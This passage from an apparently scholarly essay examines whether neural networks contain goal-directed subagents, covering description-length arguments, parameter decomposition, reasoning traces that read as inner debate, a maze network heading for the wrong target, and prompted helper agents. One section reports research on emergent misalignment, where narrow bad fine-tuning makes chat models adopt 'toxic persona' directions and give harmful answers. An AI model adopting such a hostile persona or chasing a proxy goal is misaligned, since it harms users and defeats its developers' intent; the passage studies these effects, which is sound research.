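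A defender of the rule could add a clause telling the robot to turn away from the light if someone has moved it. If the clause takes 20 bits, the rule takes 80 bits to state, 10 fewer than the subagents, and again makes the same predictions as they do. But suppose a barrier then forces the robot to turn left to reach a charger on the right, and it turns left. The rule needs another clause, which brings it to 100 bits. The subagents still take 90, because a desire to recharge already covers both cases. Goals are worth the extra bits when they cover many situations that would each need a separate clause. If the robot had followed the light instead, the same experiment would have been evidence against the subagents. Either way, a description of a single agent that wanted both things would have done as well as a description of two subagents.

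The totals also depend on the language used to write the accounts. In a language with a shorter expression for wanting something, each goal might take 20 fewer bits. The original totals would then become 752 for the single goal, 336 for the subagents and 346 for the rule, making the subagent account the shortest. The single-goal account would still be the longest, because its high total comes mainly from its mistakes.

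Switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most the length of a program that translates between the languages, whatever the data. That program could easily be longer than 30 bits, so a 30-bit lead isn't decisive. If one account predicts better than another, its advantage grows with every run and eventually outweighs the effect of any choice of language. More runs won't help us choose between accounts that always make the same predictions.

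A theorist could also cheat by giving a favourite account a one-letter name to make it look short. Dennett considers a system that transmits a picture by sending its name, such as "F". The system must be able to name every possible picture of 900 dots, so the longest names would take 900 bits. Similarly, anyone who uses a special word for "two subagents, one of which wants quiet" has to count the length of its definition. Researchers should choose a language before they see the data, use it for every account, and check whether another reasonable language changes the ranking.

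### How many patterns can be real

Dennett doesn't think one description must always be better than its rivals. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors. Brown finds some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and allows for fewer errors. Both make money. Brown says his pattern is more real, and Jones replies that he is getting just as rich with less work.

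Two interpretations of a person can disagree in a similar way. Brown and Jones might each have an account of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both accounts could be compact and reliable for years, yet sometimes disagree about what she will do, such as whether she will order steak or lobster. Each man treats the cases that only the other predicted correctly as noise. Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which beliefs Ella really has, so the choice between the accounts would depend on the observer's purposes.

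This tolerance is reasonable if we only want to predict behaviour. But two accounts that predict Ella's orders equally well could still differ on what would happen if part of her brain stopped working.

McAllister (2026) objects in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that no criterion separates patterns that reflect something in the world from patterns that don't. We can subtract any string of numbers from a set of measurements of the same length and call what remains noise, so the measurements contain every possible pattern, some with more noise than others. Scientists do pick out several patterns in the same measurements. In measurements of sea height, oceanographers find a bulge of about 20 kilometres at the equator, which they attribute to the earth's rotation. They also find differences of about 150 metres due to uneven gravity, and a difference of 0.2 metres between the two ends of the Panama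 Canal due to local causes such as currents and tides. McAllister concludes that if any pattern is real, all of them are.

Comparing description lengths rules out most of these patterns. An arbitrary string usually takes as many bits to state as the measurements do, and the remainder has to be stated too, so the whole message is longer than the measurements alone. But McAllister is right that a short description need not correspond to a separate cause, as the robot's 346-bit rule shows. His examples are also easier to accept together than rival accounts of an agent. Rotation, gravity and tides all act on the sea at once, whereas the blue-light rule and the desire to recharge give different predictions of what the robot will do when someone moves the light.

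### Short descriptions of a network's weights

Researchers who study networks can restrict the choice further by requiring the parts of a description to add up to the network itself. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and divide it into several lists of the same length, called "parameter components". For example, the weights (3, 1, −2) are the sum of (3, 0, −2) and (0, 1, 0). Many other pairs have the same sum, so a program searches for components that meet three conditions:

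- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the network's output on any given input.
- **Simplicity:** each component does as little as possible.

Braun and colleagues derive these conditions from the principle that the shortest description of the data is the best. They measure simplicity by rank. A rank-one component of a layer computes a single weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result on in fixed proportions. A matrix of rank 50 takes at least 50 such components to build.

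The researchers tested the method on small networks whose working parts they believed they knew. One network had to pass five inputs through two units and then reconstruct them, which it could do because few inputs were active at once. The method found a separate component for each input. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about 11% too small. Another network computed 100 simple functions with only 50 units. The method found a component for each function, although some components also computed part of another function. It made more such mistakes when the 50 units were divided between two layers.

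The method had an important weakness, because the researchers had to decide in advance how many components the network should use at a time. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced this choice with a trained estimate of how much the network needs each component on a given input. The estimate, g, runs from 0 for a component that the network can do without to 1 for one that it can't. During training, the program multiplies each component by

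g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 can have any strength from nothing to full. The program penalises changes in the network's output, so it can't set g too low, and it also penalises high values of g, so it can't simply declare every component necessary.

The new method recovered the five components with errors of about 1% in their size. It also corrected the earlier analysis of the network with 100 functions. Braun and colleagues had divided the weights leading out of the 50 units into about 100 components, one for each function, but the new method found a single component of rank 50, which the network used as a whole for every input. Bushnaq and his co-authors attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of how many components to allow at a time. A program that searches for a short description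 can therefore find divisions that come from its settings and not from the network.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, extended the method to GPT-2-small, an early language model, and found components for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball". Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They divided 24 of its weight matrices into about 10,000 rank-one components that the model used. The model needed an average of 205 of them, about 2%, for each piece of text.

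Their version is stricter because another program searches for the most damaging ways to remove the supposedly unnecessary components. Without that search, a fake decomposition could pass. For each text in the training data, we could invent a component that gives the right output on that text, label it necessary there and unnecessary everywhere else, and add a last component to make the sum correct. Using only the component for each text would give the right output every time, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that doesn't explain how the network works. Removing only some of the other components would expose the fake, because those left in place would interfere with the output.

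The same check can also show that a description is too short. The model correctly predicts a closing angle bracket after the text "< u , v". Bushnaq and colleagues found 14 pieces that could make this prediction with all the others removed. When the second program chose which of the other pieces to remove, the prediction failed completely, so the 14 pieces gave a very incomplete account. Yet removing two of them from the original model lowered the probability of the bracket from 0.55 to 0.05, so the short account did include pieces that matter.

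The full decomposition has limits too. It held up fairly well against a brief search for damaging removals but not against a longer one. The pieces labelled necessary also predicted text only about as well as the original model had after 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring enough resistance to cover the removals that researchers are likely to make, a practical standard much like Jones's. They don't require complete resistance because a clever enough search can exploit tiny effects of parts that hardly matter. They also acknowledge that a short list of the weights a network uses isn't the same as a short account of what it computes with them.

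None of these studies reports a component with goals, but their methods weren't designed to find one. A piece that computes one weighted sum is too simple to be a subagent. A Flatterer would have to be a large group of pieces that the model uses together when it flatters, and a description of the group in terms of its goal would have to be shorter than a description of what its members do. There might be other candidates too, since Méloux and colleagues found many explanations for a network with only a handful of units.

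### What training would favour

A system's history can make some descriptions of it more likely than others before anyone looks at its behaviour. Lycan made a history of selection a condition of having a function at all, but history can also be evidence about what a system contains. The comparison can include this evidence because a good code gives shorter descriptions to more probable accounts, and each bit saved corresponds to a doubling of the probability. If a training process made subagents a thousand times as likely relative to plain rules, it would shorten their relative description length by about 10 bits, reducing the plain rule's original lead from 30 bits to 20.

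The AI safety researcher Ryan Kidd has suggested several reasons why training or evolution might produce separate subagents, including lack of time. An animal that meets a predator may have to fight or flee before it can tell how strong the predator is. It could prepare both responses in parallel and choose between them at the last moment. This helps only if the two plans require mostly different calculations, since an animal with more time could use the same planner for each. Kidd proposes testing this with a network that receives most of the information at the start but learns the deciding fact only at its last layer. If he is right, the earlier layers should split into separate planners.

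Kidd also argues that training may find several small circuits more easily than one large one. A small circuit constrains fewer weights, so more of the network's possible settings contain it. If an environment often changes one goal but not the others, training might find a circuit for each goal and a switch between them. Separate circuits also limit damage, because a mutation that harms an animal's ability to find food may leave its ability to hide intact. A system that has to predict many agents might also contain a model of each one and come to act on those models as if it were a committee.

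These arguments support separate parts better than they support separate agents. The plans for fighting and fleeing both serve survival, so the animal could have two planners and only one goal. Modeling another agent doesn't require having its goals either, just as a chess player can work out what her opponent wants without wanting it herself. Kidd calls his ideas rough and doesn't consider it settled that human brains contain subagents. In the discussion of his argument, one reader suggested an explanation of conflicting preferences that needs no separate circuits. People can't consider every aspect of a possible future at once, so the same future may attract them when they think about one aspect and repel them when they think about another. We might then describe the conflicting preferences as subagents, although a single system produced both.

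That discussion also produced a problem for studying when a task favours separate parts. A network receives two sets of samples, A and B, drawn from bell-shaped distributions with the same spread but different averages, and has to estimate the median of the combined samples. If the averages are far apart, the task divides neatly. For example, if A is 2, 3 and 5 and B is 21, 24 and 26, one part of the network can find the largest number in A and another the smallest in B. The median is halfway between them, at 13.

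If the sets overlap, the same division gives the wrong answer. With 2, 3 and 14 in A and 5, 6 and 16 in B, averaging the largest number in A and the smallest in B gives 9.5, but the median is 5.5. The network has to compare numbers across the two sets to find it. Researchers could gradually move the sets' averages closer together, making the task harder to divide, and see whether trained networks become less modular. If they did, the result would support Kidd's claim about separate circuits, but it wouldn't show that any of them was a subagent, because the parts that find the largest and smallest numbers wouldn't have goals.

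## Published claims of subagents in trained networks, put to the tests

The Flatterer, the Diplomat and the robot at the fork are invented examples, so it was easy to say what each test would show. Researchers who work on real networks have usually run only some of the tests. Readers could easily take three of their cases for subagents: reasoning models that seem to argue with themselves, chat models that turn into hostile characters, and a maze-solving network that seems to have two goals.

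### Reasoning models that argue with themselves

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. This working, called a reasoning trace, often reads like a conversation, with a proposed step in one line and an objection in the next. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) argue that such models reason well partly because they simulate a debate among several perspectives with different personalities and kinds of expertise.

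The study collected traces on 8,262 problems from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and four ordinary chat models, including a close relative of each. Another language model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, judged the traces. After controlling for the problem and the length of the trace, DeepSeek-R1 was 34.5 percentage points more likely than its relative to ask and answer its own questions repeatedly, and 21.3 points more likely to keep shifting perspective. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 45.9 and 37.8 points.

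The judge also counted the voices in each trace and filled in a personality questionnaire for each voice. In DeepSeek-R1's trace for rewriting the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", the judge found seven voices, including an inventive one that proposed alternatives and a checker that objected to added ideas. To test whether the judge could tell voices apart, Kim and colleagues gave it 1,196 transcripts of human debates without the speakers' names. It attributed 82% of the text to the right person when there were two speakers, and 69% when there were four. But every debate had at least two speakers, so the check can't show how often the judge would make the relevant mistake of finding several people in the notes of one person arguing with herself.

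Kim and colleagues intervened on a smaller model that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1. They described its activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into patterns called features, only a few of which are active at once. One of the 32,768 features becomes active on words like "Oh!", mostly in conversation. They steered the model by adding or subtracting this feature's pattern at different strengths.

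The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without steering, it solved 27.1% of 1,024 puzzles. With the chosen feature steered at +10, it solved 54.8%, and its traces contained more questions, disagreements and changes of approach. At −10, it solved 23.8%. Kim and colleagues also steered 300 random conversational features and 300 random features of other kinds. The conversational ones raised accuracy by about 4 points more on average, but neither group came close to the chosen feature's effect.

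Doubling the model's accuracy is a large effect, and the comparison with random features makes it unlikely that just any disturbance would have done the same. But the feature isn't one of the voices. Strengthening it makes the model write more like someone who has just noticed something ("oh, wait"), and the model checked its results almost six more times per trace. Checking more often would also help a person solve more puzzles, even if she had no separate voices in her head.

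Strengthening the feature raised the score by 27.7 points, while reversing it lowered the score by only 3.3, even though the reversal reduced the questions and disagreements. If the model's usual successes had depended on an inner debate, reducing the debate should have lowered the score more. The reversal didn't remove all the debate, so this result isn't decisive, but it suggests that the model solved most of its easier puzzles by other means.

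*A closer look at the societies of thought paper*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, points out that steering can't rule out some unknown process in the model that produces both the conversational style and the better reasoning. It argues that the training experiments are more convincing. In these, Kim and colleagues rewarded a small model for correct answers and a correct format. Over 250 training steps, its accuracy on the puzzles rose from almost zero to about 58%, and its traces became more conversational although the reward didn't encourage this.

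Before the same training, they taught some copies of the model to imitate dialogues about the puzzles and others to imitate monologues with the same correct answers. After 40 steps, the first group solved 38% of the puzzles and the second 28%. With a different small model, the figures were 40% and 18% after 150 steps. According to the commentary, the copies of the first model performed almost equally well in the end, so for that model the dialogues mainly sped up learning.

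Kim and colleagues conclude that the conversational structure itself produced the benefit, but the examples they print differ in more than the number of speakers. In the dialogue, one character reaches 20 and notices that the target is 32, and the other starts to recalculate. The monologue goes straight to the solution and then checks it. The dialogues may have helped because they taught the model to recover from false starts. Researchers could separate these explanations by training another copy of the model on monologues with the same false starts.

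### What a conversational feature responds to

The steering experiment also leaves open what such a feature represents. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that are much more active in reasoning than in ordinary text, which other researchers had often taken as signs of reasoning. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data, they took the 100 best candidates and inserted a few of the words that usually activate each feature into text that contained no reasoning. These words alone raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the candidates, depending on the combination.

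They used a language model to study 248 of the remaining features. The model wrote texts that activated a feature but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased passages of reasoning so that the feature no longer responded. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature, which had to respond to reasoning however it was worded.

Ma and colleagues suggest that sparse autoencoders are biased towards such cues because training penalises the total activity of their features. Suppose a cue word such as "wait" contributes 1 to the activations in a single direction, while the reasoning contributes 0.1 in each of 100 other directions. Both contributions have magnitude 1, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. But if the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each number, the cue's contribution falls to 0.9 and the reasoning's falls to zero. The autoencoder's features can therefore mostly reflect the cue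 word even when the model is reasoning.

Ma and colleagues included the same imitation model as Kim and colleagues, but they studied a different layer with a different autoencoder, so they didn't retest Kim and colleagues' feature. Kim and colleagues described that feature as a marker in conversation and never claimed that it did the reasoning. Ma and colleagues also accept that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass their test alone.

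Their warning applies more directly to another of Kim and colleagues' findings. Steering the "Oh!" feature made traces activate about 316 more features related to personality and 391 more related to expertise, even after allowing for length. Kim and colleagues took this as evidence of more diverse perspectives. But the language model they used to sort the features by short descriptions put 20,891 of the 32,768, almost two thirds, into one of these two groups. A trace with more varied approaches would probably activate more of these features whether or not it contained more voices.

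Other work suggests that disagreement within a trace can be a bad sign. *Know When to Stop* (2026) compares 960 traces from one model on competition mathematics and reports that wrong ones contain more self-contradiction and recalculation than correct ones of similar length. According to *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026), a single early change of course is often compatible with success, while clusters of changes late in a trace tend to accompany wrong answers. These findings are only correlations, and a model may contradict itself because its reasoning has already gone wrong. They are compatible with the steering result, but they count against the idea that more debate always means better reasoning.

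None of this work tests whether the voices are agents. Nobody has identified activations specific to the checker or the inventive voice, so researchers don't yet know which activations to suppress. If they found the checker's activations, they could suppress them and see whether the objections stopped while the proposals stayed as good. They could then restore them, prevent the model from writing words such as "but" and "wait", and see whether the activations began to promote objections of another kind.

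Kim and colleagues decline to say whether a trace is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. The commentary lists three possibilities that fit the evidence. The model may have learned that certain patterns of speech are useful, it may represent several reasoners internally, or it may combine competing hypotheses in a way that reads like a conversation. The first is the simplest, and it can account for the results so far. On this account, one system has learned to write checks and corrections in the words that people use with each other.

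### Personas as directions

Developers often fine-tune a language model by training it further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are bad in some narrow way, such as computer code with security flaws, the model may start to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, attributes it to features that represent misaligned personas. One of these, a "toxic persona" feature, had an especially strong effect on misalignment. Strengthening it made misalignment more common, and suppressing it made misalignment less common. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before misalignment appeared in a sample of the model's answers.

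Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reported a similar pattern in four open-weight models. They raised the rate of misaligned answers in aligned models to as much as 62% by steering single features, and brought misaligned models back almost to the normal rate the same way. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

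A direction found in a model that is already misaligned might only describe what went wrong. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists, and compares their effects with those of random sets of the same size. This leaves the theorist fewer choices after seeing the behaviour. The paper's result is much better evidence for a hostile persona than the Waluigi theorem, which applies whatever a network contains.

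These personas are therefore real in the sense that something in the network corresponds to them and affects its answers. But a direction may be a setting rather than an agent. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the Assistant, the helpful character that chat models normally have, to a single direction. It reports that some prompts can push a model away from the Assistant's end of this axis, and that some ordinary conversations do so without anyone intending it.

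For example, suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 1, and the axis is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The model's position on the axis is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. If someone subtracts twice the direction, the activations become 1.8 and −0.6, and the position falls to 0.6. This single number can affect everything the model writes, but it can't compare outcomes or choose between ways to reach one, and neither can the delivery robot's stored address.

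Someone who believes in subagents could reply that the direction is only a switch, and that the agent is whatever it switches on. Something in the model does have to work out what a villain would say when the model answers as one, but the same machinery may work out what the Assistant would say. Steering can't distinguish between these possibilities, because adjusting a setting and activating a second agent would both change the answers. The test for a Cook and a Cleaner would help more. If the villain and the Assistant each do their own planning, some damage should spoil the Assistant's plans but not the villain's. If every kind of damage that spoils one's plans also spoils the other's, they are probably two settings of one agent.

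The origin of the features doesn't show that they have goals either. A model that learns to continue stories about villains has to predict what villains say, but it can do this without sharing their goals. There is no sign yet that a persona works around attempts to suppress it. When Vetter and colleagues suppressed one feature in a misaligned model, its answers became almost normal again, whereas a persona with the goal of doing harm might have found another way to do it. This is weak evidence, though, because a persona that gives only a few answers has little opportunity to try another way.

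*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a different explanation of the harmful answers. A language model can normally play many characters and keep them distinct. Bad fine-tuning might damage this ability, and the Assistant would then give harmful answers because the model can no longer keep any character distinct and steady. On the persona account, the ability could be intact and the Assistant could have moved towards harmful characters.

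The paper suggests an experiment to separate the two explanations, neither of which needs a second agent. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful examples while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. They would then test it with new characters and new questions. If the Assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct and steady, the harmful shift wouldn't require a collapse. Vetter and colleagues report a recovery after adjusting one feature, which could hardly rebuild a lost ability. Their result already counts against a complete collapse, though a partial one remains possible.

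### A maze network with two destinations

In an earlier paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a much smaller network, with 3.5 million weights, that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five squares in the top right corner. When the cheese was placed elsewhere after training, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went towards the corner.

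Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, depending on the context. They ascribe these goals to the whole network, but a reader could easily picture a Cheese-seeker and a Corner-seeker competing inside it.

They first tried to predict the network's choices in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner divided. Always predicting the cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time, while a simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of the three, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, mattered even after they allowed for the number of steps. An efficient planner's choices would depend only on the number of steps, since the walls block the straight line. The network seems to respond partly to how near the cheese looks.

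About halfway through, the network represents the maze in 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. In eleven of them, the activations marked the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels with ones from other mazes, using 200 mazes in all. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The 11% is from disruption unrelated to the cheese's position, so most of the effect comes from where the channels place the cheese.

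They could also redirect the network by changing one activation out of 32,768. When they set it to a high value, the network often headed for the matching part of the maze. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct path to the target. In mazes 13 squares wide, this mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

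Two further interventions targeted the supposed goals more directly. Mini and colleagues recorded a layer's activations in the same maze with and without cheese, and called the difference the "cheese vector". Subtracting it made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the corner by comparing mazes whose paths reached further up with mazes whose paths stopped lower. Adding it attracted the network to the corner, but subtracting it didn't keep the network away. When they subtracted the cheese vector and added the corner vector at the same time, both effects occurred.

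Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which suggests that the vector conveys where the cheese is, not how much anything wants it. If so, the eleven channels are more like the delivery robot's map than like a Cheese-seeker. Adding the vector also didn't make the network seek cheese more strongly, as it should have if the vector set how much a Cheese-seeker wanted cheese, unless the network was already seeking it as strongly as it could.

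The network has two destinations because of how it was trained. During training, a network that headed for the corner would usually end up near the cheese, so training rewarded both habits and did little to separate them. The rule "go towards the top right, but turn towards the cheese if it looks near" describes the resulting behaviour fairly well. A single agent with two goals would also fit. To support the claim that there are two subagents, someone would have to show that the network has two route finders, for instance by damaging its ability to reach the cheese without affecting its ability to reach the corner.

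The network also may not meet the definition that Kenton and colleagues proposed, on which an agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. Its weights no longer change, so it could walk to an empty corner in a thousand mazes and do the same in the next. Its goal might be to reach the corner, but then it should adapt if the controls changed so that "up" moved it down, and Mini and colleagues didn't test this.

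### Two systems with parts by design

A useful comparison is with systems whose parts are already known, such as a group of separately prompted language models, which software developers call subagents. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this kind of division is worthwhile.

They treat a job as a series of steps. One step depends on an earlier one if forgetting the earlier step would make the later action noticeably worse. A dependency is a "bridge" if removing it would split the job into two unconnected pieces. For example, someone planning a trip might compare hotels, choose one, and then look up how to get there from the station. If finding the route requires only the hotel's address, that dependency is a bridge, and a helper could find the route without reading any hotel reviews.

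Dividing the job at a bridge can reduce the amount of reading. Suppose a job has four equally long steps, and an agent rereads all its earlier steps before each new one. A single agent rereads 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 steps. If two agents take two steps each, each agent rereads one of its own steps, for a total of 2. The second agent also reads one step from the first agent's half before each of its two steps, which brings the total to 4.

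Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing ways of dividing work and with their own method, which starts a helper only where it predicts a bridge. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the scores were:

| Type of task | Single agent | Three existing methods | Division at predicted bridges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks | 76.7 | 67.5 to 71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing whole programs | 48.7 | 41.0 to 47.4 | 49.2 |
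| Research reports | 51.5 | 48.4 to 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7 to 65.9 | 71.8 |

The existing methods did worse than a single agent on both kinds of programming task, where the steps depend closely on each other. Division helped more with research and everyday tasks. The results with a second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, were similar, except that the single agent was also slightly ahead at writing whole programs.

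On the everyday tasks, the new method did best with a limit of four agents, scoring 71.8, compared with 62.5 for a limit of two and 64.0 for six. These tasks had an average of 2.82 bridges, and cutting that many would divide a job into 3.82 pieces. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is why four agents worked best. That is plausible, but they identified the bridges after the runs, and one such match could be a coincidence.

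Unlike the voices in a reasoning trace, each of these helpers has its own record of what it has read and done, and the main benefit of dividing the work comes from keeping these records separate. In a trace, the model can draw on everything it has written so far, whichever voice comes next, so if inner debate helps it reason, it must do so in some other way. Like the second model that screens a chatbot's requests, each helper has abilities that still need explaining.

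The other comparison is a mixture-of-experts network. Some of its layers contain many small networks, called "experts", and a router that selects a few of them for each piece of text. If the router gives three experts scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and uses the top two, it might combine their outputs in the proportions 2 to 1. The experts have separate weights, and engineers can record exactly when the network uses each one. But an expert needn't specialise in a subject such as law, despite its name, and it works by multiplying and adding the numbers it receives. Calling an expert an agent would require the same evidence as calling any other part of the network an agent.

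A network can evidently produce a trace full of voices without having built-in parts that correspond to them. DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture of experts, but Kim and colleagues' results for other models count against identifying the voices in its traces with those experts. QwQ-32B has no such experts, yet it differed more from its ordinary relative in conversational behaviour than DeepSeek-R1 did from its own. The imitation model that they steered has no such experts either.

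The table shows how the three cases and the separately prompted helpers do on the tests. "Not tested" means that none of the studies described above reports a result.

| Test | Inner debate | Personas | Maze network | Prompted helpers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parts have a known location? | No, only passages of text | Yes, directions in the activations | Partly, eleven channels that track cheese | Yes, by design |
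| Does strengthening a part have the expected effect? | Not tested for any voice | Yes | Yes for the corner, no for the cheese | Not tested |
| Does weakening a part have the expected effect? | Not tested for any voice | Yes | Yes for the cheese, no for the corner | Not tested |
| Can damage spoil one part's planning and spare another's? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does a goal predict what the part does better than a plain rule? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
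| Does the part find another route when someone blocks the first? | Not tested | No sign of it, on weak evidence | Not tested | Not tested |
| Does the part adapt when its actions have new effects? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
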